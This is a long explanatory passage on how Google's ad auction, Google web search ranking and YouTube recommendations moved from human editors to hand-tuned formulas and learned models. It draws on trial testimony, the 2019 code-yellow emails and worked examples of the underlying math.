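By 2013 the click rate in Google's auction was a model's prediction. McMahan, Holt and colleagues (2013), in *Ad Click Prediction*, described the system, which used logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no event. The model describes each showing of an ad by its features, such as words in the search and words in the ad. Every feature has a weight. The software adds up the weights of the features present to get a sum $s$ and converts it to a probability:

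$$P(\text{click}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}$$

If the weights add up to −4, the predicted chance of a click is 1.8%. Adding a feature with a weight of 0.5, such as the ad repeating a word from the search, raises it to 2.9%.

The model learns after every showing by subtracting its prediction from the outcome (1 for a click, 0 for none) and moving the weight of each feature present by a small multiple of the difference. With a prediction of 2.9%, the difference is 0.971 after a click, which raises the weights, and -0.029 after a non-click, which lowers them. These changes cancel out if about one showing in 34 (2.9%) gets a click, so the weights settle when the predictions match the actual click rate.

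Much of the paper is about making this work with billions of weights. In some of Google's models, half of the distinct features appeared only once in billions of training examples, so the engineers found ways to avoid storing weights for them. They also gave each feature its own learning rate, so that a rare word's weight would change more with each new example than the weight of a word that had already appeared a million times. Separate learning rates reduced the model's ranking error (the chance that it scores a random unclicked ad above a random clicked one) by 11.2%. The team considered even a 1% reduction large.

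Logistic regression is among the easiest learned models to interpret, because an engineer can look up any weight and see which way it pushes the prediction. But hundreds of features are typically active for one ad, so listing their weights would do little to explain to an advertiser why the prediction was 2.5% and not 3%. The model had a single layer of weights, and the many-layered neural networks that ad systems have since adopted are even harder to interpret.

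The auction also helps explain why Google used learned predictions for ads before it relied on them for web results. In a talk on the paper, McMahan and colleagues noted that the search engine gets paid only if the user clicks, so predicting clicks comes close to predicting income. The auction also needs actual numbers, because the price depends on the ratio of two click rates. Ordinary search results need only an order, and Google earns nothing when someone clicks one. Google's engineers kept a largely hand-made formula for ranking those results, though the search and ads teams clashed in 2019 over how far search should serve the ad business.

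### What an advertiser can work out

The $1.00 advertiser in the earlier example was paying $0.67 a click. That price can rise even if its bid, its ad and its place at the top stay the same.

| What changes | New price per click |
|---|---|
| Google's prediction for the winning ad falls from 3% to 2.5% | $0.80 |
| Google counts the runner-up's click rate as 1.2%, not 1% | $0.80 |
| Looser keyword matching brings in a rival that bids $1.25 with a 2% click rate | $0.83 |

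In the first case, users may have lost interest in the ad. In the second, Google may have learned something about the runner-up, or it may have adjusted the formula to raise prices. The advertiser sees a higher bill either way and can't tell why.

A US court found that Google adjusted its auctions in ways that raised prices. In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had unlawfully maintained monopolies in general search and in search text ads. MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict* quotes the finding that Google had charged "supracompetitive prices for general search text ads", meaning prices above what competition would have allowed. In its opinion on remedies, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) called the practice intentional and recalled that Google had raised prices in small steps so that advertisers would mistake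 the increases for the auction's ordinary "noise".

Closing slides from the U.S. Department of Justice quote Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, on whether a monopolist could influence an auction by changing the algorithm that runs it. Varian replied, "If he changes the algorithm, you get a different answer," but he conceded only that such influence is possible. The court's finding about how Google planned its price increases is stronger evidence.

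Google's main answer is that it won its position fairly. In *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, Mulholland (2026) wrote for the company, when it gave notice of appeal, that people use Google because they want to. PPC Land's *google asks appeals court to throw out its entire search monopoly loss* (2026) reports that Google's brief of May 22, 2026 argued that the judge had applied the wrong legal standard at nearly every stage. An appeals court could accept that argument and overturn the ruling without finding that the price increases never happened. Both sides asked for oral arguments as soon as December 9, 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

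The remedies opinion also describes what advertisers could see and control by September 2025. Google's reports listed the searches that triggered an ad and the keyword that matched each one, with totals for the ads people clicked. They didn't give figures for each time an ad appeared, and since 2020 they had included less information about searches that produced few clicks, a change Google attributed to privacy. Advertisers still chose their keywords and could exclude specific searches, but since 2014 they couldn't limit an ad to exact matches for a keyword. Looser matching put more bidders into each auction, which raised prices.

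Many also used autobidding, in which software sets the bid for each auction, the one number in the auction that advertisers used to control. Google's vice president for search ads testified that this largely removed the need for exact matching. Kinshuk Jerath, the plaintiffs' marketing expert, replied that keywords determine which searches an ad competes for, while autobidding determines only how much it offers. That seems right, but no advertiser testified that the old option was still needed, and the court refused to bring it back.

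The court also refused to order reports on each showing of an ad. It did require Google to disclose important changes to its text ad auctions, over Google's objections that this would be burdensome and might reveal trade secrets. Since reporting every change could mean thousands of disclosures a year, the court left the plaintiffs and a technical committee to decide which changes are important enough to disclose. It noted that advertisers, who had complained of a "black box", do work out bidding strategies from the auction's rules and respond when the rules change.

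Much of what advertisers lost had little to do with machine learning. Overture had chosen to show its bids, and Google could publish its predicted click rate for every ad in an auction. Advertisers could then check their prices with a calculator, even if nobody could explain the predictions.

### Amazon's editorial recommendations

In April 2023, Amazon replaced a block of publishers' product recommendations in its search results with more ads. Marketplace Pulse's *Amazon Demotes Organic Results in Search* describes an earlier layout in which these recommendations filled the fourth row, among ads, top-rated products and Amazon's own brands. Most of the ordinary results appeared in the sixth row or lower.

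Amazon's removal of editorial recommendations from its search results only partly shows advertising displacing editorial judgment, because the recommendations were already a mixture of the two. Digiday's *Amazon quietly removes editorial recommendations from search results* reports that products had to meet criteria such as having more than 100 reviews and a rating above four stars, and that many people regarded the program as pay-for-play. Jon Elder, who runs a consultancy for Amazon sellers, said people paid PR firms to get into it. Two other executives whose companies worked with sellers said the recommendations had been performing poorly. Amazon said it regularly made changes after assessing what its services did for customers, but it gave no test result. Elder said most sellers were happy with the change because another pay-per-click slot would lower bids.

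## Google web search: why engineers kept a hand-made formula

By 2013 Google's ad auction relied on click predictions from a learned model. The engineers who ranked the company's ordinary web results had more click records than any rival, but still wrote most of their ranking formula by hand. They began to rely on learned models in 2015, yet in 2025 one of them still described almost every ranking signal as hand-crafted. Clicks had helped to shape those signals all along, however. The formula had also already replaced people who chose websites one at a time.

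### Directories and links

Early web users often found sites through a directory, a catalog that editors arranged by subject. Jerry Yang and David Filo started Yahoo's directory in 1994 as a list of sites they liked, and the company later employed staff to review sites and file them under headings. The Open Directory Project, founded in 1998, relied on volunteers for this work and let other companies reuse the results.

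Editors could keep junk out of a directory and describe a site in a sentence. But they mostly listed whole sites, and someone with a question about black spots on rose leaves wants a particular page. The web also grew far beyond what any staff could read. Search engines that indexed pages automatically covered much more of it, but they ranked pages by the words they contained, and spam was overwhelming the results.

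Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, added evidence from links. Their formula, PageRank, treats a link as a recommendation, which counts for more if the page making it is itself well recommended:

$$PR(p) = \frac{1-d}{N} + d \sum_{q \to p} \frac{PR(q)}{L(q)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page $q$ that links to $p$, and $L(q)$ is the number of links on $q$. The constant $d$ is usually 0.85. $PR(p)$ is the share of time someone would spend on page $p$ if they clicked links at random and, 15% of the time, jumped to a random page instead.

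Suppose the web has three pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and C links to A. A computer starts with equal scores for all three and reapplies the formula until the scores stop changing, at about 0.39 for A, 0.21 for B and 0.40 for C. A and B have one incoming link each, but A scores much higher because it receives all of the score that C passes on, while B receives only half of what A passes on.

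PageRank is a written rule that involves no training and ignores clicks. It still depends on human selection, because it pools the choices of millions of site owners about what to link to. Google's engineers also used the words in a link. Pandu Nayak, then head of search quality, explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial, Day 24* (2023) that those words usually describe the page the link leads to, so they are a good clue to what that page is about.

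Yahoo began using Google's results in 2000 to supplement its directory and made them its main results in 2002. It closed the directory in 2014, and the Open Directory shut down in 2017. The directories' editors probably lost out more because they covered too little of the web and worked too slowly than because they chose badly.

### A learned model that Google left on the shelf

By 2008 Google was combining about 200 signals in a formula its engineers had tuned by hand. This surprised Anand Rajaraman, an entrepreneur who wrote about data mining, because the task looked ideal for machine learning, with plenty of examples to learn from and a manageable number of inputs. *Machines versus humans at Google* (2008), a post on Greg Linden's blog, quotes Rajaraman's account of what Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, had told him. Google had already built a machine-learned model that was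 as good as the hand-tuned formula on the company's own measures of quality, and sometimes better, but didn't use it to rank results.

Norvig gave two reasons why engineers kept the hand-made formula. The first was hubris, because the people who had built the formula believed they could beat a learned model. Second, the search team feared that a learned model would make catastrophic errors on searches unlike anything in its training data, and thought the hand-made formula was less prone to them.

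An average can hide errors of this kind. Suppose engineers compare two rankers on 1,000 searches, using a 100-point quality scale. The learned ranker scores 1 point higher on 990 searches and 90 points lower on the other 10. Its average is 0.09 points higher, even though it returns nearly useless results for one search in a hundred. If the test omits those 10 strange searches, its average lead rises to a full point.

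The fear was reasonable, but Norvig offered no evidence that the hand-made formula did better on unusual searches, and his first reason is grounds for not taking the engineers' word for it. The account is also secondhand.

Nayak, testifying for Google fifteen years later, gave a related explanation. He said that from 2004 to 2014 the search team held a "deeply philosophical position" that it had to understand in detail how its systems worked. Things invariably went wrong, and engineers who understood the formula could trace a failure to its cause and fix it. This is a better argument than Norvig's second reason, because it holds even if the hand-made formula fails just as often.

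### RankBrain and a new head of search

Before 2015, engineers chose each function themselves and sometimes used data to set its parameters. RankBrain, launched that year, was a neural network that took the text of a search and of a page and produced a relevance score. It turned words into lists of numbers, learned from large amounts of text, so that words with similar meanings had similar lists. If it had learned that a page was relevant to "repair a bicycle", it would also give that page a good score for "fix a bicycle". This was most useful for rare searches, which have few or no clicks to learn from. However, RankBrain ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

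Nayak called RankBrain the biggest single improvement to search quality he could remember. The model Norvig described had performed about as well as the hand-made formula, and the team had kept the formula. Engineers seem to have been willing to give up some understanding of the system for a large gain in quality, but not for roughly equal results.

Amit Singhal, who had run Google search for years, left in February 2016. The Christian Science Monitor's *After losing a pioneering leader, where is Google's AI search going?* reports that he had approved RankBrain but hesitated to use machine learning more widely, because it was unpredictable and its workings were hard to inspect. His successor, John Giannandrea, had led machine learning work at Google. The article reports that RankBrain scored 10% higher than Google's engineers on search evaluations, but doesn't describe the test.

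Google added more learned models in the years after Giannandrea took charge in 2016, but it didn't hand ranking over to them. In March 2017, the Google analyst Gary Illyes told a conference that machine learning wouldn't take over most of the ranking algorithms because it was too hard to debug, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google: Machine Learning Won't Take Over The Google Algorithm* (2017).

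### What "hand-crafted" meant

The fullest descriptions of the formula come from two calls in early 2025, whose notes became exhibits in the government's antitrust case against Google. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Kim says almost every signal is hand-crafted, apart from RankBrain and a later model called DeepRank. He explains that signals are made this way so that "if anything breaks Google knows what to fix".

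Both calls took place while the court was deciding what data Google would have to share with competitors. Lawyers for Google, consultants and an academic expert joined the engineers. Google wanted to show that its quality came from years of engineering and that rivals with access to its data could copy the results cheaply, and Kim and Nayak made both points several times. The preference for formulas that engineers can repair is still credible, because Norvig and Illyes described similar concerns years before the dispute over data. Kim's statement about "almost every signal" has no such independent support.

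"Hand-crafted" also meant something narrower than it sounds. Engineers take a quantity, such as the number of sites linking to a page, and pass it through a curve, often the S-shaped one that Google's ad model used to turn a sum of weights into a probability. They then have to decide where the curve should rise. In an invented example, a page linked from $x$ sites scores

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-m)/10}}$$

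and $m$ is the midpoint, where the score reaches one half.

| Sites linking to the page | Score with the midpoint at 50 | Score with the midpoint at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 80 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

If engineers found that spammers could easily buy 80 links, they could move the midpoint to 100. The spammers' pages would lose most of their score, while a page with 200 links would lose almost nothing. A legitimate page with 80 links would also lose most of its score, and the engineers could predict this before making the change.

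Kim explained that in the extreme case, a person looks at the data and picks the midpoint. For most signals, Google instead runs a regression, a statistical method for fitting a curve, on data that include the content of pages, users' clicks and the labels that paid raters assign. The numbers therefore come largely from data, though engineers could overrule them.

The way Google combined signals also made them easier to inspect. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025), it built each top-level signal by adding up the logarithms of raw signals, with a weight on each:

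$$S = w_1 \log x_1 + w_2 \log x_2 + \dots$$

With this form, doubling $x_1$ always adds $w_1 \log 2$ to the score, whatever the other signals are. Engineers also designed each signal so that increasing it always moved a page's score in the same direction. A neural network guarantees neither property. During the call, Nayak searched for "james allan umass" and opened an internal debugging tool, which listed the ten results with their total scores and their scores on each top-level signal. He could compare any two results and see on which signals one scored higher.

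Engineers used this knowledge to repair failures. Google had judged pages partly by how many others linked to them, and advertisers responded by building large sites of useless articles to show ads to searchers. Kim recalled that these "content farms" paid students 50 cents an article. The farms were a clear case of Goodhart's law, and Google set up a page quality team around 2008 to deal with them. By 2025 PageRank was only one input to a broader quality score. Kim described PageRank as a measure of distance from a known good source, which suggests that somebody first has to decide which sources are good.

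Kim thought Google had a big advantage over Microsoft because Google's engineers could repair their formula, while Microsoft's used machine learning to optimize complex functions and then had trouble fixing them. The evidence for this is weaker. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2024) found that Bing's desktop results were about as good as Google's, even though Google received nine times as many searches as all its rivals combined. If learned ranking were a serious handicap, Bing's desktop results would probably be worse than Google's.

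### A table of clicks

Kim named three fundamental signals, which he called A, B and C: anchors (links), body (the words on the page) and clicks. The click signal measures how long a user stayed on a page before returning to the results. Together, the three signals determine how relevant Google considers a page to a search.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Navboost Is Not A Machine Learning System & More DOJ Leaks* points out that Google had denied for years that it used quick returns to the results page in this way. The formula may have been easy for Google's engineers to inspect, but website owners couldn't see it, and Google had given them a misleading account of it.

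The best-known click signal is Navboost. It counts how often, over the most recent 13 months, people who made a given search clicked a given page, with separate counts by location and type of device. Search Engine Land's *The ABCs of Google ranking signals* quotes testimony from Eric Lehman, a former Google engineer, that Navboost was "just a big table" and not a machine learning system. Anyone with access can look up a search and see how many clicks each page got. In 2017 Google cut the table from 18 months of data to 13, and Nayak testified that search quality didn't change meaningfully.

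Although the phrase "hand-crafted" suggests a smaller role for user data, the court found that it directly improved quality at every stage of search, from choosing which pages to collect to ordering the results. The court quoted an internal Google document that called learning from user feedback "perhaps the central way that web ranking has improved for 15 years". Thirteen months of Google's user data was equivalent to more than 17 years of Bing's.

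Nayak said Google avoided ranking pages simply by predicted clicks, because people can easily manipulate clicks and because clicks are a poor proxy for a good experience. He also described an early signal that compared how often Google showed a link with how often people clicked it. The signal had the position bias that Radlinski and Joachims had found in their academic search engine, and would have kept the first result on top even if the second was better. A Google engineer devised a version that accounted for position.

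Clicks also favor old pages, which have had longer to collect them. Someone looking up a sports team wants this morning's report, which may have no clicks yet. And a page can't get clicks until the search engine shows it. Google's software narrows hundreds of billions of indexed pages to tens of thousands that match a search, then to several hundred for detailed scoring, and finally to about ten. Users will never give feedback on most of the pages it evaluates.

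### Sixteen thousand raters

Google wrote down what it wanted from search results and paid people to apply that standard. Rajaraman reported in 2008 that "armies of raters" judged results for randomly selected searches, and that their ratings, not click-through data, guided changes to the formula. The Noisy Channel's *How Google Measures Search Quality* (2008) recognized this as the Cranfield paradigm, a method from early research on library catalogs in which researchers assemble a set of searches, have people judge which documents answer them, and score each system against those judgments.

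Nayak described how it worked by 2023:

1. Google publishes guidelines, about 160 pages long, that explain what makes a result relevant and what makes a source reliable.
2. About 16,000 raters around the world study them and take a test.
3. Google gives the raters a sample of searches with their results, and they rate how well each result serves the search.
4. Software combines the ratings for each search, then for the whole sample, into an information satisfaction (IS) score from 0 to 100.

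To convey the scale, Google estimated the effect of removing Wikipedia from its index, which would cost about half a point.

Nayak called the guidelines Google's "product spec", meaning a statement of what search should be. They are a form of editorial judgment because they give reasons in words. Mr. Gates, the wire editor, wrote down his reasons after rejecting a story, whereas Google writes its reasons beforehand. Raters never decide what appears on a particular results page. Engineers adjust the formula, look at how the average score changes and decide whether to launch the change, so the guidelines affect what searchers see only through that average.

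The standard sometimes conflicted with clicks. Nayak testified that when Google improved the quality of pages at the margin, the results of live experiments tended to look worse. If engineers demote a page with a misleading headline, people click less or go looking for the page, and the experiment counts this as a loss. Google ran live experiments but didn't use them as its main measure of quality. A company that ranked by clicks alone would have rejected some of the changes Google made.

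Google checked its raters against user behavior in one respect. Its search team had long believed, "almost as an article of faith" in Nayak's words, that a higher IS score made search more helpful. Data scientists tested this by changing the quality of results and measuring how much people used search. They found a roughly linear relationship between quality and use over the range they tested, but warned that it might not hold for larger changes. Nayak was struck that people responded to changes they couldn't have consciously noticed.

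This is consistent with the Bing bug that increased the number of queries, if people search more on the day they get bad results but come back less often afterward. In that case, the number of searches is a misleading measure over a week but a more useful one over a year.

People can also use an average to justify ignoring complaints. In December 2018 Vint Cerf, one of the internet's inventors and a Google executive, told Ben Gomes, then head of search, that Bing had found something Google couldn't, and that Google seemed to be "forgetting a lot of old stuff". Gomes replied that Google was ahead on its metrics, though its push for fresh results might have made results somewhat less relevant. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Transcript of Bench Trial* (2023) records the exchange and Gomes's testimony that only a systematic evaluation could settle the point. He was right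 that one search couldn't settle it, but an evaluation could miss the same problem if its sample or guidelines gave too little weight to old pages.

### The 2019 code yellow

Google kept search and advertising apart so that search engineers wouldn't have to think about revenue. Keeping them apart became harder in early 2019. On February 1, finance staff asked the search team to raise its targets for daily desktop users in Germany and the United States by a total of three to four million. Shashi Thakur, who led a large group of search engineers, refused to accept the new targets. He told colleagues that his team had no way to produce a chosen number of users through the product, and that "there was a good reason our founders separated search from ads". The argument continued for five days in the email thread *Getting ridiculous* (Gomes, 2019).

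Nick Fox, the head of product for search, tried to explain the ads team's view by comparing Google to a factory, where revenue is price times quantity. The ads team worked systematically on price and thought the search team wasn't doing enough about quantity. Fox agreed, because search wasn't trying to maximize quantity. He added that the ads team's approach had produced strong revenue growth and had also led to two and a half screens of ads on phones.

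Thakur compared search to a shopping mall. Each store is a user's task, each product the user looks at is a query, and each purchase is a click on an ad. His team wanted people to return to the mall often and finish each errand quickly. Over time, people who like the mall will visit more stores and buy more. On any one visit, though, they might look at fewer products if the store is well run. His team couldn't maximize queries "unless we abandon work on efficient journeys".

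On February 5, Jerry Dischler of the ads team declared a "code yellow", Google's term for an urgent problem, over search revenue. His email, which Darin Fisher (2019) of the Chrome browser team forwarded to Gomes, listed three causes: searches were growing more slowly than forecast, changes meant to raise revenue were running late, and some groups of advertisers were spending less. Dischler asked the search and Chrome teams to investigate the slow growth in searches. The code yellow would end when revenue had met its forecast for at least a week and the changes meant to raise revenue were on track.

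Gomes wrote the next morning that search was "getting too close to the money". He thought it was good to aim for more queries and users, and fine to help investigate lost queries, but not to help with lost revenue.

When the seven-week code yellow ended in March, Prabhakar Raghavan, then head of ads, wrote to Gomes that "heroic" work on revenue per search had met the target, but that queries were still weak and would need "drastic steps". In a draft reply that he showed to two colleagues, Gomes wrote that Google could easily raise queries in the short term, for example by turning off spelling correction or improvements to ranking. He worried more that using queries to decide which changes to launch would gradually have a "subtly bad" effect, even if everyone agreed not to do such things. A team that would never turn off spelling correction might still find reasons to prefer a version of a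 page that made users search one more time.

At trial, Gomes played this down. He said that he had written the draft in a moment of annoyance and never sent it, and that Google would never have done such things. He also said the dispute ended when the search and ads teams agreed to stop using raw queries and to count "semantic user needs", which group related searches together. Someone who searches for "costume" and then "Halloween costume" has made two queries but has one need, so giving them the right results on the first search doesn't lower the count. The new measure still tracks growth, but it is much harder to raise by making search worse.

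*Important SQV Update* (Dischler, 2019), an email thread from that spring, shows the ads team facing a second quarter below plan and asking the Chrome team for help increasing searches. One option was to reverse a change to Chrome's address bar. The head of Chrome objected that everyone agreed the reversal would be worse for users. Dischler didn't want to "poison the culture of any team", but he asked his colleagues "how badly do we want to hit our numbers this quarter?" He also mentioned "ranking tweaks", which in context seem to concern suggestions in Chrome, not web results. He added that the search team was hurrying out a new mobile layout that would be very good for revenue.

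Google responded that its ad systems and the ads it shows don't affect its ordinary results, according to a spokesperson quoted in a Bloomberg report that The Star carried as *Google's 2019 'Code Yellow' blurred line between search, ads*. The emails don't contradict this, since they contain no case of anyone changing the web ranking formula to make money. But the statement doesn't rule out revenue influencing what the search team works on and how the page looks, and the emails show pressure on both. In his draft, Gomes complained that most new staff had gone to projects aimed at growth, which he later called an overstatement. He left the job about a year later, and Raghavan took charge of search as well as ads, but that sequence alone doesn't show that Gomes lost the job because of the dispute.

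### Language models enter the formula

Meanwhile, learned models were taking on more of the ranking. DeepRank used BERT, a language model that Google researchers published in 2018, which interprets each word using the words around it. Nayak gave the example of the search "can you get medicine for someone pharmacy". Google used to return a good page about filling prescriptions, but with DeepRank it returned one about whether a friend or relative can collect a prescription for you. Nayak called this the largest improvement since RankBrain. By 2023 an even larger model, MUM, had contributed to about 90 changes to search in a year.

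Engineers tried to keep these models open to inspection. They found they could break DeepRank's output down into parts that resembled the older signals, and that combining the two gave better results than before. The court found that the newer models hadn't replaced Navboost, which still beat them at some tasks, such as keeping results fresh. Google balanced the models' scores against each other and against the older signals. Nayak's team had insisted on detailed understanding before 2015, but he conceded that deep learning systems are much harder to understand. He testified that Google hadn't turned its ranking over to them and still exercised "a modicum of control".

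RankEmbed goes further from the old formula. It converts the search into one list of numbers, $u$, and each page into another, $v$, and scores the match by multiplying them together:

$$\text{score} = u \cdot v = u_1 v_1 + u_2 v_2 + \dots$$

An engineer can check the multiplication, but the individual numbers aren't labeled, so there is no midpoint to adjust. In 2023, Nayak praised the version of RankEmbed built on BERT, especially for its results on rare searches. In the 2025 call, he described RankEmbed as extremely fast and very good on common searches, but sometimes poor on rare ones. That weakness is close to the worry Norvig reported in 2008.

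Google was already using RankEmbed in FastSearch, which finds web pages that the Gemini chatbot can base its answers on. In January 2025 Nayak also said that Google was rethinking search "from the ground-up", with language models playing a larger part in finding, ranking and presenting results. One constraint was how long the models took to run.

A year later Google was still using the older systems. In January 2026 Elizabeth Reid, the head of search, asked the court to suspend its order to share data with competitors while Google appealed. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026) quotes her affidavit, which describes page quality and freshness signals, RankEmbed, and a relative of Navboost called Glue that draws on thirteen months of search logs. Google's engineers had kept the formula simple enough to understand, so the company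 was anxious to keep it secret. Reid wrote that "fighting spam depends on obscurity" and objected to giving competitors Google's spam scores, because a leak would show spammers which pages Google trusted.

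## YouTube: from counting views to counting minutes

YouTube, which Google bought in 2006, had already disbanded its home-page editors when it launched a recommendation system in 2011 that aimed to get as many clicks as possible. At the time, Google's search engineers still refused to rank web pages simply by predicted clicks. Within months YouTube decided it had chosen the wrong measure, and in 2012 it replaced views with time spent watching.

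### Featured Videos

In late 2006, some users suspected that companies were paying for the "Featured Videos" on YouTube's home page. YouTube (2006) replied on its blog that a team of editors chose them all and tried to balance the subjects. In YouTube's *Behind the Features* (January 2007), an editor called Big Joe explained a week of his picks. He featured a spoof about Apple because it was the week of an Apple trade show, and a video of a man drawing a perfect freehand circle because it "deserved even wider exposure".

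The editors, known as coolhunters, worked for Mia Quagliarello. They changed the selection every four hours and took suggestions by email, including some from Justin Bieber's mother, according to The Hustle's *'Coolhunters,' explained*. Tubefilter's *Get Featured on YouTube Homepage if You're On the Rise* (2010) estimated that a place on the home page was worth tens of thousands of subscribers.

YouTube's editors never controlled most of what people watched. Lists such as "Most Viewed" and "Most Discussed" appeared beside their picks, according to the New Statesman. Most viewing came from searches and from links that people shared on other sites.

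YouTube disbanded the coolhunters in 2010. Quagliarello told WHYY's *'Peak algorithm'* that after Google bought YouTube, executives pushed for videos that would keep people on the site longer, and her team found it hard to prove it made money. She had felt like "a gazelle on the Serengeti", with engineers and algorithms as the lions. The Hustle adds that software was cheaper, especially as YouTube expanded abroad. Tubefilter suggested that YouTube also had a legal motive, because Viacom was suing it for $1 billion over copyright, and paying people to look through uploads could undermine its claim that it couldn't monitor them. That is plausible, but Tubefilter cited nobody at YouTube. None of these accounts mentions a test comparing the editors with software, as Yahoo had done.

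In January 2011, YouTube gave signed-in users a new home page. The main space showed a personalized list of recommendations, subscriptions and friends' videos, and Featured Videos moved to the right-hand side.

### Four clicks to find a fight

Cristos Goodrow took charge of YouTube's search and recommendations in early 2011, the year the company launched a machine-learning system to maximize views. Views rose sharply and everyone was pleased. Then the team looked at what individual users did during a visit. In an interview with Tandon for Businessworld, Goodrow described a user who searched for a boxing match and clicked on a promising thumbnail, but the video showed someone talking about the fight. The user clicked on four videos before reaching footage of the match.

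Each wrong video counted as a view, so the system had learned to make it harder for viewers to find what they wanted. A bug in Bing had accidentally raised the number of queries in much the same way, whereas YouTube's software was doing what its engineers had asked. Goodrow compared it to a rocket booster, which takes a product very quickly in whatever direction it points.

Video makers had also learned how to attract clicks. In a 2012 post explaining its change of metric, YouTube admitted that its old system rewarded videos for getting clicks whether or not anyone kept watching, and gave "cleavage thumbnails" as an example.

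### "Watch time, and only watch time"

Goodrow proposed the new metric in a September 2011 email with that subject line. He tells the story in John Doerr's *Measure What Matters*, a book about corporate goal-setting. He asked colleagues to imagine a search for how to tie a bow tie that returns two videos. One teaches it clearly in a minute, while the other is full of jokes, lasts ten minutes, and may or may not teach the viewer to tie one. Google's search staff wanted to rank the short video first, but Goodrow preferred the long one because he saw YouTube's job as keeping people "engaged and hanging out with us".

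Colleagues also objected that views would fall, which would reduce revenue because YouTube showed ads only before videos. Goodrow accepted that both would fall, at least at first. He argued that people who spend more time on YouTube must be happier with it, which would eventually bring in more advertising and more video makers.

This is a decent argument against counting clicks. People who click on a video are guessing from its title and picture, while someone still watching after five minutes has seen what it contains and could have left at any point. The bow-tie example is much less convincing. Goodrow says that viewers are "by definition" happier watching seven minutes of a ten-minute video than all of a one-minute video, but his critics disputed this. Shashi Thakur later defended the opposite view at Google, that people who finish an errand quickly will come back more often.

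After six months of argument, YouTube switched its recommendations to watch time on March 15, 2012, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015) reports that the number of visitors held steady and watch time rose significantly. Some video makers phoned to say that YouTube was broken. One, who had quit a job to make what Goodrow considered misleading videos, could no longer pay the mortgage.

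Other creators tried to work out the new rules. Some shortened their videos so more viewers would finish them, and some made them longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned that neither would necessarily help, because it wanted videos that lengthened a person's whole visit.

By 2015, watch time was growing by 50% or more a year. The change of metric can't explain all of that growth, since the time people spent watching on phones was doubling each year. The immediate rise in March 2012 is better evidence that the switch itself made people watch for longer.

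### A billion hours a day

In November 2012, YouTube's leaders set a goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016, about ten times the current level. They told staff that even a billion hours was less than 20% of the time the world spent watching television. Goodrow told his boss that he would resign if they missed the deadline.

From then on, he says, YouTube "never did anything without measuring impact on watch time". Engineers looked for changes that might increase watch time by as little as 0.2%, and in 2016 they found around 150. If each had added 0.2%, together they would have raised watch time by about 35% (1.002^150 ≈ 1.35). YouTube reached the goal that autumn. Goodrow (2017) told the public in *You know what's cool?* that the hours represented enjoyment.

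YouTube did make some decisions that it expected to reduce watch time, such as no longer recommending tabloid-style videos. One of these, "World's Worst Parents", had a thumbnail of a baby in a pot on a stove. Watch time was down half a percent after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than before the change. A team that cared only about watch time and judged the change on three weeks of data would have reversed it.

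Susan Wojcicki, who became YouTube's chief executive in 2014, kept the goal but worried that it was too absolute. She called it "a religion at YouTube, to the exclusion of nearly all else".

### How the model predicts seconds

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes YouTube's recommendation software at the time. The software first chose a few hundred candidates from millions of videos, then ranked them. The Morning Paper (2016) summarizes both stages.

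To find candidates, the system represents each video $i$ by a learned list of numbers, $v_i$. It averages the lists for the videos a user has watched, does the same for words the user has searched for, and adds facts such as location. A neural network turns all this into one list for the user, $u$. Engineers train the network to predict which video the user will watch next:

$$P(\text{next video is } i) = \frac{e^{u \cdot v_i}}{\sum_j e^{u \cdot v_j}}$$

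The denominator is the same for every video, so the most likely videos are those with the largest $u \cdot v_i$, and software can find these quickly. Because the training data come from the past, the model tends to favor older videos. To counter this, the engineers include each training example's age as an input and set it to zero when the model makes recommendations.

The second stage uses hundreds of facts about the user and each candidate video to predict how long the user will watch it. YouTube's engineers adapted the logistic regression that Google used for ads. Each time an item is shown, this method adjusts the model's weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted and actual outcomes. YouTube multiplies the adjustment by the number of seconds watched if the user clicked the video, and leaves it unchanged if they didn't.

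Suppose YouTube shows a video 1,000 times to similar people, and 20 of them click and watch for 300 seconds each. The 20 clicks push the prediction $p$ up by $300 \times (1-p)$ each, and the other 980 showings push it down by $p$ each. Training settles where these balance:

$$20 \times 300 \times (1-p) = 980 \times p, \quad \text{so} \quad \frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{6{,}000}{980} \approx 6.1$$

The prediction $p$ is now 0.86 and no longer represents the chance of a click. Instead, the odds, $p/(1-p)$, approximate the average watch time per showing in seconds. The odds are about 6.1, while the true average is 6,000 seconds over 1,000 showings, or 6.0. The odds are slightly higher because they divide by only the 980 showings that got no click. In general, they are too high by a factor of $1/(1-c)$, where $c$ is the click rate. The overestimate is about 2% here, but it would be 25% if one showing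 in five got a click.

The same arithmetic shows what the new metric repaired and what it didn't. The numbers below are invented.

| Video | Clicks per 1,000 showings | Seconds watched per click | Odds | True seconds per showing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk about a fight, with a misleading thumbnail | 100 | 20 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Footage of the fight | 20 | 300 | 6.1 | 6.0 |
| One-minute guide to tying a bow tie | 20 | 60 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

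The misleading video ranks first by clicks, but switching to watch time puts the real footage first. On a home page where all three videos compete, watch time would rank the bow-tie guide last, below the misleading video, even though everyone who clicked on the guide watched to the end.

### Surveys and evaluators

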